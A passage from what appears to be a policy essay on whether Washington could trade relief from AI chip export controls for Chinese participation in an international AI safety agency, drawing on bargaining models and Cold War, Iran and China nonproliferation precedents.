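This is a commitment problem, in which each side would benefit from a binding promise that it can't make. Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism can produce preventive wars, surprise attacks by states that gain from striking first, and failed bargains over things that affect future power.

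Repeated exchange offers a partial solution. In a later paper, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon describes states as first bargaining over the terms of cooperation and then enforcing them. He models the enforcement phase as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if neither had. When players expect to play again, the prospect of losing future cooperation can deter them from cheating.

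Suppose Washington spreads the relief over time. In each period it gives China relief worth 15, and China then bears membership costs of 10, so China gains 5. If China quits just after receiving a payment, it saves 10 once but loses 5 in every later period. How much those later losses matter depends on China's discount factor, δ, which is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. A δ of 0.9 means that a gain of 10 next period is worth 9 now. The later losses are worth:

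5δ + 5δ<sup>2</sup> + 5δ<sup>3</sup> + … = 5δ ÷ (1 − δ)

China stays if this is at least as large as the 10 it would save by leaving:

5δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 10
5δ ≥ 10 − 10δ
15δ ≥ 10
δ ≥ 2/3

In general, China's discount factor must be at least the cost of membership divided by the payment. If Washington paid 20 a period, a discount factor of 1/2 would be enough. If China valued the agency's safety work at 5 a period, its net cost would fall to 5, and with payments of 15 a discount factor of only 1/3 would be enough. A government that shares some of Washington's worries about AI is therefore cheaper to bring into the deal and easier to keep in it.

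Doubts about whether Washington will keep paying have the opposite effect. Suppose China's δ is 0.9, but it sees only a 70 percent chance each period that the American payments will continue. It then gives the next payment a weight of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is below 2/3, so it takes the current payment and leaves. To stay, it would have to put the chance at about 74 percent or higher. The reversals in US chip policy since 2025 give Beijing reason to think the chance is low, and an American election would give it another.

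Fearon argues that concern for the future makes a deal durable but can also delay it, because governments that expect to live with an agreement for a long time have more reason to hold out for better terms.

The calculation also assumes that the installments have no known end. Suppose Washington promises four installments worth 15 each, the same total of 60 as in the original example. After the fourth, China can save 10 by leaving and has no further installments to lose. Washington can foresee this, so it won't deliver the fourth. The third then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules it out, then the second and the first. If both governments reason this far ahead, the deal never starts. In practice, a government might continue for a while to protect its reputation, but the deal is still most likely to fail at the final installment.

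China's own chip production could create such an end even if Washington sets none. Suppose relief loses a tenth of its value each period because Chinese factories improve. Over five periods it is worth 15, 13.5, 12.2, 10.9 and 9.8, and the last value is below China's cost of 10. If both sides can predict that the deal will fail in the fifth period, they lose the reason to cooperate in the fourth, and so on back to the first. Washington could keep relief worth 15 by offering more or better chips each period, but these would be the steadily growing concessions that Fearon describes.

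### When inspection reveals too much

The calculation so far assumes that Washington knows at once when China stops complying. If China can stay in the agency, break its rules secretly and keep collecting the payments for several periods, cheating becomes more attractive. With detection after two periods instead of one, the condition becomes δ<sup>2</sup> ≥ 2/3, so China's discount factor must be at least 0.82. With detection after four, it must be at least 0.90. Inspections that catch cheating sooner can therefore sustain the trade even if China is somewhat less patient.

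But inspections also reveal information unrelated to compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state can arm secretly and another can monitor it. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it (the transparency requirement). They must also not learn so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal (the security requirement). If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states make no agreement that needs inspectors.

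A simplified version of their condition, again with invented numbers, shows how chips could make this harder. Suppose the deal is worth 40 in total, and Washington could offer all of that to China as a reward for complying. A secret Chinese project has a 25 percent chance of success in each period, and success would be worth 100 more to China than getting caught. If the project itself costs almost nothing, the expected gain from cheating is 0.25 × 100 = 25. China loses the reward of 40 if the project succeeds and becomes visible, or if inspectors catch it before it succeeds. If *d* is their chance of catching an unfinished project, they deter cheating when:

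40 × (0.25 + 0.75*d*) ≥ 25, so *d* ≥ 0.5

Now suppose that the American chips China received under the deal raise the project's chance of success to 40 percent. The expected gain from cheating rises to 40, and the condition becomes:

40 × (0.4 + 0.6*d*) ≥ 40, so *d* ≥ 1

The inspectors would have to catch every attempt. Easing chip export controls to persuade China to admit inspectors can therefore require more intrusive inspections, which China may find too dangerous to accept.

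Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections reveal only whether each side is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that catches the other cheating is in the same military position as if it had never made the deal. This result does not fully apply to a trade in which the US supplies chips. If China took the chips and then openly left the deal, Washington would know immediately but would face a stronger rival than before.

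The evidence comes from negotiations with Iraq after 1990, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, the office that hid weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspections thorough enough to prove disarmament could also have helped his enemies overthrow him. The cases show that officials worried about this trade-off between proving compliance and staying secure, and sometimes refused inspections because of it. But they cannot show how many of the failed agreements would have succeeded without it, since distrust and domestic politics also played a part.

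The severity of the problem for AI would depend on what inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which could require visits to many military bases. Large AI clusters resemble the plants, because inspectors could count the chips in an internet company's data centre without learning much about the Chinese military. They would learn far more if they examined the programs running on the chips, or if the army used the same building. An agreement on the number and location of chips is therefore easier to reach than one on how China uses them. American laboratories and agencies also have secrets, so the United States would face the same choice about what to let inspectors see.

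Coe and Vaynman suggest an international agency as one remedy. Its neutral inspectors could see everything and report only whether each country was complying. Beijing would have reason to doubt their neutrality, because the CIA infiltrated earlier UN inspection teams in Iraq. The other main remedy is to rely less on inspectors. Better satellites made some Cold War agreements possible without them, and at one missile factory a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. A device that measured the size of a training run without exposing the model or its data would do the same for AI.

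### Evidence from real and simulated negotiations

Examples of successful linkage prove little by themselves, because failed negotiations often leave less of a record. Political scientist Paul Poast therefore collected failed attempts to form military alliances as well as successful ones. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) uses matching to compare negotiations that were similar except that only some included an offer on trade. It finds that these offers substantially increased the chance of agreement in negotiations held between 1860 and 1945. His earlier dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, put the increase from offers on economic matters at 36 percentage points.

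That is a large effect, but probably only part of it would carry over to chips. Governments that badly wanted an alliance may have been more willing to offer trade, and matching can correct only for differences that the researcher can measure. More importantly, would-be allies often welcome each other's growing strength, because a trade concession that makes a partner richer also makes it more useful in a war. In the chip trade, the United States would be strengthening a rival, which would make the offer less attractive. Poast's result supports the general claim that adding a second issue can rescue a negotiation, but the 36 points are not an estimate of how much an offer of chips would improve the odds with China.

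Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, also tested whether linkage helps states keep their promises. The paper looked at buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. These states are in constant danger of invasion, so others hesitate to ally with them or to honour the alliance later. According to the dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those in other alliances, and their partners took advantage of them less often. Trade brings benefits year after year, so a partner that broke the alliance stood to lose future benefits, much as China would under continuing payments. This is some support for paying over time, though states may have granted trade terms mainly to partners they already meant to defend.

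More recently, *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing whether language models can predict the effects of AI policies, included a simulation of the dispute over the October 2022 chip controls. Thirteen language-model agents each played one participant in the dispute, including the US and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and AI laboratories, Taiwan and the European Union. Each agent had a record of its participant's past actions and aims. Over six rounds of proposals, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese participant. Most of the joint projects belonged to two rival efforts, one to secure Western chip supplies and the other to make China self-reliant.

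The researchers then required every agent to include a rival in its proposals. This time 37 of 72 coalitions included both US and Chinese members. Their deals included a class of weaker chips that both sides would verify, a truce that exchanged market access for an end to retaliation, and an exchange of compute for safety commitments. The agents still did not trade the most advanced chips.

This is weak evidence about what governments would do. Le and colleagues attribute the difference between the two runs to the instruction. The benchmark checks predictions about whether a policy passes, whom it affects and whether it helps or harms them, but not whether these coalitions resemble real ones. Separate agents scored 0.65 out of 1 on predicting who gains and who loses, while a single model that considered all the participants together scored 0.77. The agents drew on public records, which contain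 little about private offers. They also relied on models trained on text from as late as about 2024, when writers had already been describing a split between rival blocs for two years.

Real events also contradict the first run. In 2025, the United States and China exchanged chip design software for rare earths, the kind of reciprocal deal between rivals that the agents never made on their own. The second run is no better as a forecast, because the researchers had told the agents to work with a rival. Its proposal for verified weaker chips still fits Fearon's reasoning, since Washington could sell such chips in small amounts and stop if China broke the agreement.

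## Lessons from bargains with the Soviet Union and Iran

During the Cold War, the United States repeatedly tried to trade things the Soviet Union wanted for limits on Soviet weapons or conduct, and in 2015 it made a similar trade with Iran. These cases show where such bargains tend to fail and how well governments have kept promises to lift a penalty or reimpose it, but they are not enough to predict how China would respond to an offer of chips.

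| Case | Proposed exchange | Who needed it more | Could Washington take its side back? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage, 1969–72 | Arms talks and trade for Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East | Washington, over Vietnam | Yes, until it signed | Arms agreements, but little help over Vietnam |
| Jackson–Vanik, 1972–75 | Normal tariffs and credits for freer emigration | Moscow, while it expected large credits | Yes, after 18 months and then yearly | Moscow refused |
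| ABM Treaty, 1972 | US limits on missile defence for Soviet limits on the same | Neither by much | Yes, at six months' notice, but rebuilding would take years | Lasted until Washington left in 2002 |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Limits on US missile-defence research for deep nuclear cuts | Moscow | Not for ten years | No agreement |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | US missiles in Europe for Soviet ones | Moscow, by 1987 | Only by building new missiles | Lasted until Washington left in 2019 |
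| Iran deal, 2015 | Sanctions relief for limits on enrichment and inspections | Iran | Yes | Washington left in 2018, and UN sanctions returned in 2025 |

### Arms talks and Vietnam

Two weeks after taking office, President Nixon wrote to his defence secretary that the great issues were connected, and that Soviet leaders could not expect to benefit from cooperation in one place while exploiting tension in another (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). Moscow wanted talks on limiting strategic nuclear weapons. Nixon proposed to time them according to progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, and to keep open the option of holding no talks. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told reporters that arms control might otherwise become a "safety valve" that let political conflicts continue more safely.

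Nixon kept the link between arms talks and other political issues loose. He rejected any artificial connection between particular steps and told congressional leaders that progress on one front was not "a condition" of progress on the other. But Soviet diplomats heard a firmer message. According to a memorandum in the University of North Texas web archive, an American told the Soviet diplomat Sedov that the new administration wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before it committed to arms talks. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, called such a link unfortunate, according to a State Department note attached to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

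The Soviet Union could not have secured a settlement in Vietnam even if it had wanted to. Nixon told President de Gaulle that the Soviets supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons, but he also recognised that their rivalry with China made their position delicate. No one defined how much Soviet help would be enough to meet Washington's condition. Washington in effect dropped it, opening strategic arms talks in November 1969 while the war continued and signing the first agreements with Moscow in May 1972, eight months before the Paris accords on Vietnam.

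The link may still have restrained Moscow. Two weeks before the May 1972 summit, the United States mined North Vietnam's ports, but Soviet leaders received Nixon anyway, apparently because they valued arms control and trade too much to cancel. Nixon had wanted more than this, which suggests asking for something that the other government controls and that both sides can recognise when it happens. For example, Beijing can decide whether inspectors enter a Chinese data centre, but it cannot guarantee that no Chinese company ever trains a dangerous model.

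### Trade and emigration

Trade was the other reward Nixon could offer. The Senate Finance Committee's *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974) include a trade agreement, a settlement of Soviet wartime debts and a record of the Export-Import Bank credits that Moscow used to buy American equipment. The two governments signed the trade agreement in October 1972. It would have given Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries, but Congress had to approve those tariffs, and some members wanted a specific concession in return.

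In August 1972, the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their education. The fees could reach the equivalent of several tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel or the United States (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*). In October, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik introduced legislation to deny normal tariffs, government credits and trade agreements to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow stopped charging the fees before the end of the year, more than two years before the amendment became law. The threat alone may have won this concession, which required little of Moscow and was easy for outsiders to confirm.

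The effect on emigration itself is much harder to establish.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1971 | 14,300 | |
| 1972 | 31,300 | Exit fees, first Jackson–Vanik bill, trade agreement |
| 1973 | 34,800 | |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress passes the amendment in December |
| 1975 | 13,209 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement in January |
| 1976 | about 14,000 | |
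| 1977 | 16,736 | |
| 1978 | nearly 29,000 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Arms treaty in June, Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | under 22,000 | |
| 1984 | under 1,000 | |
| 1990 | 213,042 | |

The figures up to 1975 come from a paper at the Reagan Library, and other counts differ slightly. The Jewish news agency JTA gives the 1976 figure in *Jackson-Vanik Measure Failed to Put Dent in U.S.-Soviet Trade* and the 1977 to 1980 figures in *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*. The 1984 figure is from the Helsinki Commission's *Religious Persecution in USSR* (1985).

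Kissinger blamed Congress for the fall in Soviet emigration, according to JTA's *Kissinger*, but emigration had already dropped by 42 percent in 1974, before the Jackson-Vanik amendment passed. Timing is also a problem for the law's supporters. JTA's *Laws to Reduce Soviet Bars to Emigration Under Attack* credits the campaign for legislation with raising emigration from 1971, but the largest proportional jump came the year before Jackson and Vanik introduced their bill. The campaign better explains the numbers for 1972 and 1973.

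Emigration tracked Soviet hopes of agreement with Washington more closely than it tracked the law. It rose while the two governments were negotiating over arms and trade, and collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan ended those negotiations. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, the encyclopedia article that gives the 1990 figure, argues that emigration soared whenever Moscow sought American trade benefits. JTA's *Soviet Jews and Camp David* reports that Marshall Shulman, a US official, credited the later recovery to members of Congress. They had told a visiting Soviet delegation that the amendment would stay until Moscow eased its restrictions. On this view the amendment worked as a standing offer of trade benefits in return for freer emigration, although the 1990 figure also owes much to Mikhail Gorbachev's wider reforms.

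### Why Moscow rejected the trade agreement

In October 1974, Kissinger and Jackson reached an informal understanding on emigration, which Moscow rejected three months later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface*. Kissinger explained the rejection in a news conference printed in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975). The president could waive the amendment for only 18 months at first, though the trade agreement was supposed to run for three years. To waive it, he also had to tell Congress that he had received assurances about Soviet emigration, and Moscow said it would repudiate any such statement. Soviet diplomats had described their country's practice to Kissinger in private, and Congress now required the president to present these descriptions as promises to the United States.

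Congress had meanwhile reduced what the Soviet Union stood to gain by passing a separate law that limited new Export-Import Bank credits for the country to $300 million over four years. Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion. Kissinger called the limit "undoubtedly an important factor", and Jackson argued that emigration mattered little to Moscow compared with credits, according to JTA's *Jackson*. Soviet media instead complained about interference in Soviet affairs and seldom mentioned the credit limit, according to the CIA's *Trends in Communist Propaganda*.

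Jackson had an obvious motive to clear his own amendment of blame, and Soviet editors would rather defend sovereignty than admit disappointment about money. But the two explanations are compatible. Soviet leaders might have accepted some public embarrassment for $40 billion, and had much less reason to accept it for $300 million. They could also get credit and technology from other industrial countries, as Kissinger later complained. Washington would face the same problem if it made China's concession more public and humiliating while Congress cut the number of chips on offer.

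The amendment also remained in force long after the Soviet Union collapsed. Pregelj reports that it still applied to Russia in 2005, even though the president regularly certified that Russia was complying. Congress did not lift it until 2012. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that Congress may keep a penalty in place even after a country meets the American condition for removing it.

### The missile-defence system that Congress would not fund

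The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted systems that shoot down incoming missiles. If one side could protect itself, the other would have reason to build more missiles to get through, so both could save money by staying vulnerable.

The United States had started building the Safeguard system. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* shows that Nixon and Kissinger first wanted it as a real defence against small or accidental attacks. It became a bargaining chip largely because Congress disliked it. *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), a set of talking points for defending the agreements, says that the full system could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances" and that even a version with four sites had support mainly as a bargaining chip.

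That support was awkward, because a system that a government builds only to trade away has little bargaining value once the other side knows its purpose. The State Department warned that the Russians' incentive to negotiate limits might almost vanish if they thought Safeguard was unlikely to go ahead. Beijing's hope that Washington will drop the chip controls anyway similarly weakens the controls as leverage.

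Moscow accepted strict limits even so, and Safeguard may be only part of the reason. In 1970 the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital. Kissinger apparently expected a refusal. But Soviet leaders had already concluded that a race in missile defence was against their interests, according to the National Security Archive, and the proposal let them keep the system around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger then spent more than a year trying to get more sites than they had asked for, but ended up with a much smaller system than they wanted.

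Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up nationwide missile defences, and satellites could see the large radars that such defences need. The treaty lasted thirty years, until President George W. Bush withdrew to build new defences.

### Reagan's refusal at Reykjavik

In 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme for a much more ambitious shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which would include weapons in space. Three years later he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland, where they discussed eliminating most or all of their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev would agree to the cuts only if SDI was limited.

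By the last session, the two sides' positions looked close. Reagan offered to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years while continuing the research, development and testing that it allowed, according to the Soviet record in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986). Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory. Reagan thought Congress would stop funding it on those terms, so he regarded a ten-year limit as the end of the programme, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. He wrote in his diary, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell," according to Klein's account for the History Channel.

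Opponents of trading away the chip controls can point to what happened next, because Reagan refused to accept limits on SDI and still got a treaty. Politburo notes show that within two weeks Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on research, according to the National Security Archive. By then it was too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his main advisers. But in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for an agreement on missiles in Europe, and the two sides signed one that December.

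Reagan may also have lost a larger deal, because he turned down very deep nuclear cuts to protect SDI, which never produced the shield he imagined and which Washington dropped in 1993. Yet it is doubtful that he could have carried out those cuts. The National Security Archive reports that the US military opposed even a plan to abolish only ballistic missiles, and demanded huge spending on conventional forces to replace them.

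Linking the issues held up for several months an agreement on European missiles that both governments wanted, much as Sebenius warned that an extra issue can destroy a possible deal.

### Missiles or Gorbachev?

The agreement on European missiles began with a NATO threat. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach western Europe but not the United States. On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers decided to deploy 572 American missiles in western Europe from 1983 unless negotiations made this unnecessary. German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979) reproduces their communiqué.

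Talks began in November 1981 and failed. The Soviet delegation walked out in 1983 after the West German parliament approved deployment, according to Wikipedia's *NATO Double-Track Decision*. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed each country to inspect the other's sites. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

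NATO's double-track decision is the leading example for people who favour pressure first and concessions later. ENRS's *NATO's Double-Track Decision* takes the argument furthest. It says Moscow could neither give up its missiles nor keep up with NATO's technology, and that the decision therefore marked the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union as a superpower.

The timing suggests that NATO's missiles alone do not explain the INF Treaty. They began to arrive in November 1983, and for the next sixteen months, under Yuri Andropov and then Konstantin Chernenko, Moscow made no deal. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and faced the same missiles in growing numbers, but his aims went well beyond removing that threat. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many US officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, but it helped lead to the INF Treaty, according to the National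 Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). *Geneva to Moscow*, a study of the period's summits, describes how Reagan, in Moscow in 1988, took back his phrase "the evil empire", and interprets this as recognition that Gorbachev's reforms were producing a different Soviet Union.

NATO's missiles still mattered, because without them Gorbachev would have had to ask his generals to scrap the SS-20s for nothing. He might have managed some cuts, since he announced a unilateral reduction of 500,000 troops in December 1988, but eliminating the missiles entirely would have been much harder. NATO's deployment therefore probably determined the terms of the treaty, while the change of Soviet leader determined whether and when there would be one. A policy modeled on the INF case has to allow for the possibility that pressure on Beijing will achieve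 nothing until the government there changes, and Washington cannot control when that happens.

NATO had also told Moscow from the start what would make the missiles unnecessary, but the United States has never told China which AI commitments would end the chip controls. Beijing therefore can't know what it would get in return for cooperating.

### Iran and the snapback procedure

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is closer in form to the proposed trade, because it exchanged economic relief for limits and inspections. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent usual in weapons. It would also keep no more than 300 kilograms of this uranium and run only about 5,000 of its 19,000 enrichment centrifuges. In return, the United States, the European Union and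 the United Nations would lift their nuclear sanctions. Iran needed the deal more urgently than the other parties, because sanctions had cut its oil exports by about half. It also had to act first. Relief began only in January 2016, after IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had made the main changes.

The negotiators expected that Iran might cheat after it had been paid. Restoring UN sanctions would normally take a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, reversed the effect of the veto through a procedure called snapback:

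1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that another party has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the relief, and any permanent member can veto it.
3. If the Council adopts no such resolution, the old sanctions return automatically.

Skadden's *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (2025) says that the complaining party can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the parties have resolved the problem, and that the restored sanctions do not apply retroactively.

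The Iran nuclear deal protected the other parties well against an Iranian breach but gave Iran almost no protection against an American one. The United States broke the deal first, in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, though IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. He did not need snapback because those sanctions were under his control. Iran had no comparable way to penalize the United States, so its only real response was to stop complying, which it did in stages from 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

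In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Most Security Council members replied that a country outside the deal could not invoke snapback, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. Iran's foreign minister cited this precedent five years later, according to Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025).

Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025, citing clear Iranian violations and nuclear sites that inspectors could no longer monitor, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Their right to do so was due to expire on 18 October, but they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Iran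 to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that on 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief. A week later the Security Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025).

Six earlier UN sanctions resolutions on Iran applied again from the evening of 27 September, New York time, according to AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025). They restored an arms embargo, a ban on enrichment and restrictions on missile work, Nichols reports in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (2025).

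The procedure worked as intended, and no veto stopped it. But Iran refused to recognise the result. It argued that the Europeans had in effect left the deal and had skipped the deal's steps for settling disputes, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. Britain answered that the resolution required only a party's notification, as the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records. The sanctions also did not restore Iran's nuclear limits, and Iran responded by announcing that it would suspend a new inspection agreement with the IAEA.

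Snapback is useful mainly as a threat, and by 2025 the threat to Iran was weak. American sanctions had already deprived Iran of most of the deal's benefits for seven years, so it had less to lose from the return of UN sanctions. In a chip trade, Washington could restore its own controls within days, and no other country could veto the decision. China would have no protection and would have to trust that the next president would not leave the deal the way Trump left the Iran deal in 2018.

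### How long the bargains lasted

The two arms treaties each lasted about three decades, while American participation in the Iran deal lasted less than three years and the Soviet trade agreement never took effect. Under both treaties, each side gave up the same kind of weapon and could see for itself whether the other had complied. In the other two bargains, the sides exchanged different things, and a later president or Congress could change the American part without any action by the other side.

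That comparison favours equal limits on AI over a trade of chips for inspections, but it rests on very few cases, all of them famous. The treaties also had the advantage of Senate approval, and the bargain with Iran might have lasted longer if a different candidate had won the 2016 election.

The United States was also the first to leave each of the three agreements that took effect. It had a serious complaint about one, the INF Treaty, which it accused Russia of violating by building a banned missile. But Beijing would notice the pattern, and American negotiators who discuss only the risk of Chinese cheating would leave out the risk of US withdrawal.

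### What the other side received

None of these bargains gave the other side the main means of making the weapon under negotiation. Lower tariffs would have helped Moscow sell goods. The ABM Treaty limited American interceptors but did not help Soviet engineers build their own. Under the INF Treaty, the United States destroyed its missiles in Europe rather than handing them over. Iran received money, some of which it could have spent on centrifuges, but Washington did not sell it any.

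If the United States paid China in advanced chips, China would still have them after the deal collapsed. Iran would likewise have kept any centrifuges it received under the nuclear deal, but Washington did not pay in centrifuges. The historical record therefore probably makes a chip trade look safer than it is, especially for the period after a breach.

The closest exceptions are partial. Export-Import Bank credits paid for American industrial equipment, and critics later claimed that precision grinding machines sold to Soviet factories in 1972 had helped make Soviet missiles more accurate. At Reykjavik, Reagan went further and offered to share SDI, his planned missile shield, once it worked. Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union equipment for oil wells or dairies.

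## Lessons from bargains in which China was paid to join

Since 1991, China has accepted new commitments in return for benefits from other countries at least four times. The United States lifted sanctions in return for promises about missile exports, opened nuclear trade after promises about Iran, and took a Chinese police laboratory off the Entity List to restart cooperation against fentanyl. Richer countries also paid China to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These cases are better evidence of how China bargains than the Soviet and Iranian ones, but most concern what Chinese companies sell abroad, not what China may do at home.

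### Missiles for Pakistan

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), set up in 1987, is a group of governments with guidelines against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The guidelines have no legal force, so the United States backed them with its own sanctions. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2012) describes how Washington used those sanctions against Chinese sales to Pakistan, mainly of the short-range M-11 missile.

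| Date | What China did or promised | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Had transferred M-11 technology to Pakistan | Blocked exports of satellites, supercomputers and missile technology |
| November 1991 to March 1992 | Tentatively promised to follow the MTCR | Waived the sanctions |
| November 1992 | Delivered 34 complete M-11s, according to a former CIA official | Made no finding until 2000 |
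| August 1993 | Had transferred more M-11 equipment | Blocked exports of some satellites |
| October 1994 | Promised not to export missiles "inherently capable" of exceeding the MTCR limits | Waived the sanctions in November |
| 1995 to 1999 | Reportedly helped Pakistan build missile factories | Imposed no missile sanctions |
| November 2000 | Promised not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export rules | Found that complete missiles had gone to Pakistan, but waived sanctions and resumed satellite licensing |
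| Early 2001 | A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts | Imposed sanctions in September that blocked satellite exports |
| August 2002 | Published its missile export rules and a list of controlled items | Prepared for a summit in October |

Washington restored satellite trade three times, in 1992, 1994 and 2000, and each time received a Chinese promise that partly repeated an earlier one. If the CIA official was right, China delivered the complete missiles only eight months after the first waiver. American critics therefore think China repeatedly traded the same promise for concessions.

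The promises did become more precise. After the first, the two sides disagreed about whether China had accepted only the MTCR's guidelines or also its annex, which lists the parts and equipment that members control. The words "inherently capable" in the 1994 statement mattered because a seller can bring a missile under the range limit on paper by quoting a heavier warhead. But the statement covered only complete missiles, and the reported help then moved to factories and components. The 2000 promise covered help with developing missiles, and the 2002 rules included a control list modelled on the MTCR's.

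Chinese exports also narrowed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* quotes Vann Van Diepen, a State Department official, as saying that China no longer sold complete missile systems covered by the MTCR or complete production lines for them. He added that the remaining sales were not at the government's behest. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, Evan Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in this gradual change.

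Medeiros's account fits the end of the story better than the charge of simple cheating, because a government that wanted only the rewards had no need to write export rules that its own companies would resent. But some of the restraint required little sacrifice, since Pakistan had less need to buy complete missiles once it could make them in factories that China had helped to build. Sales of parts also continued. The George W. Bush administration sanctioned Chinese organisations on 20 occasions, mostly over missile and chemical transfers, and the Obama administration had done so 18 times by January 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. In 2025 the US Treasury was still penalising Chinese suppliers to Iran's missile programme, according to the same service's *China: Nuclear and Missile Proliferation*.

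An AI agency could expect something similar if it asked China to control Chinese companies. State laboratories might comply within a few years, while small private firms might keep breaking the rules for decades.

### Why Washington took eight years to find a breach

American intelligence agencies had many reports of M-11s in Pakistan by 1997, and in September 1999 they publicly confirmed that the missiles were there. The State Department replied that it needed a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet decided. Some officials reportedly argued that the missiles did not count because they were still in crates. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee accused the administration of delaying the necessary paperwork, and Kan cites a report that a senator forced a decision by holding up the appointment of a State Department official.

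The law explains much of this reluctance. It required sanctions once the government formally found that a transfer had occurred, and a finding that China had exported whole missiles would have blocked far more American exports than a finding about parts. Satellite makers would have lost business. The director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control told the Senate in *Testimony* (1998) that the failure to penalise China was linked to satellite policy.

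Washington had also weakened its leverage by approving satellite exports for other reasons. After the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, Congress banned satellite exports to China unless the president waived the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers Under U.S. Satellite Export Policy* lists seven satellite projects for which President Clinton issued waivers in 1996 alone. That August, the press reported an intelligence estimate that China was supplying blueprints and equipment for a Pakistani missile factory.

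A chip trade would create the same incentives. Nvidia and its suppliers would earn billions of dollars as long as Washington did not declare China in breach. If the only penalty were to cut off all sales at once, officials would want near-certain proof before using it. Penalties scaled to the breach would be easier to use. It would also help if someone other than the government that profits from the sales decided whether a breach had occurred.

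### What Chinese engineers learned from the satellites

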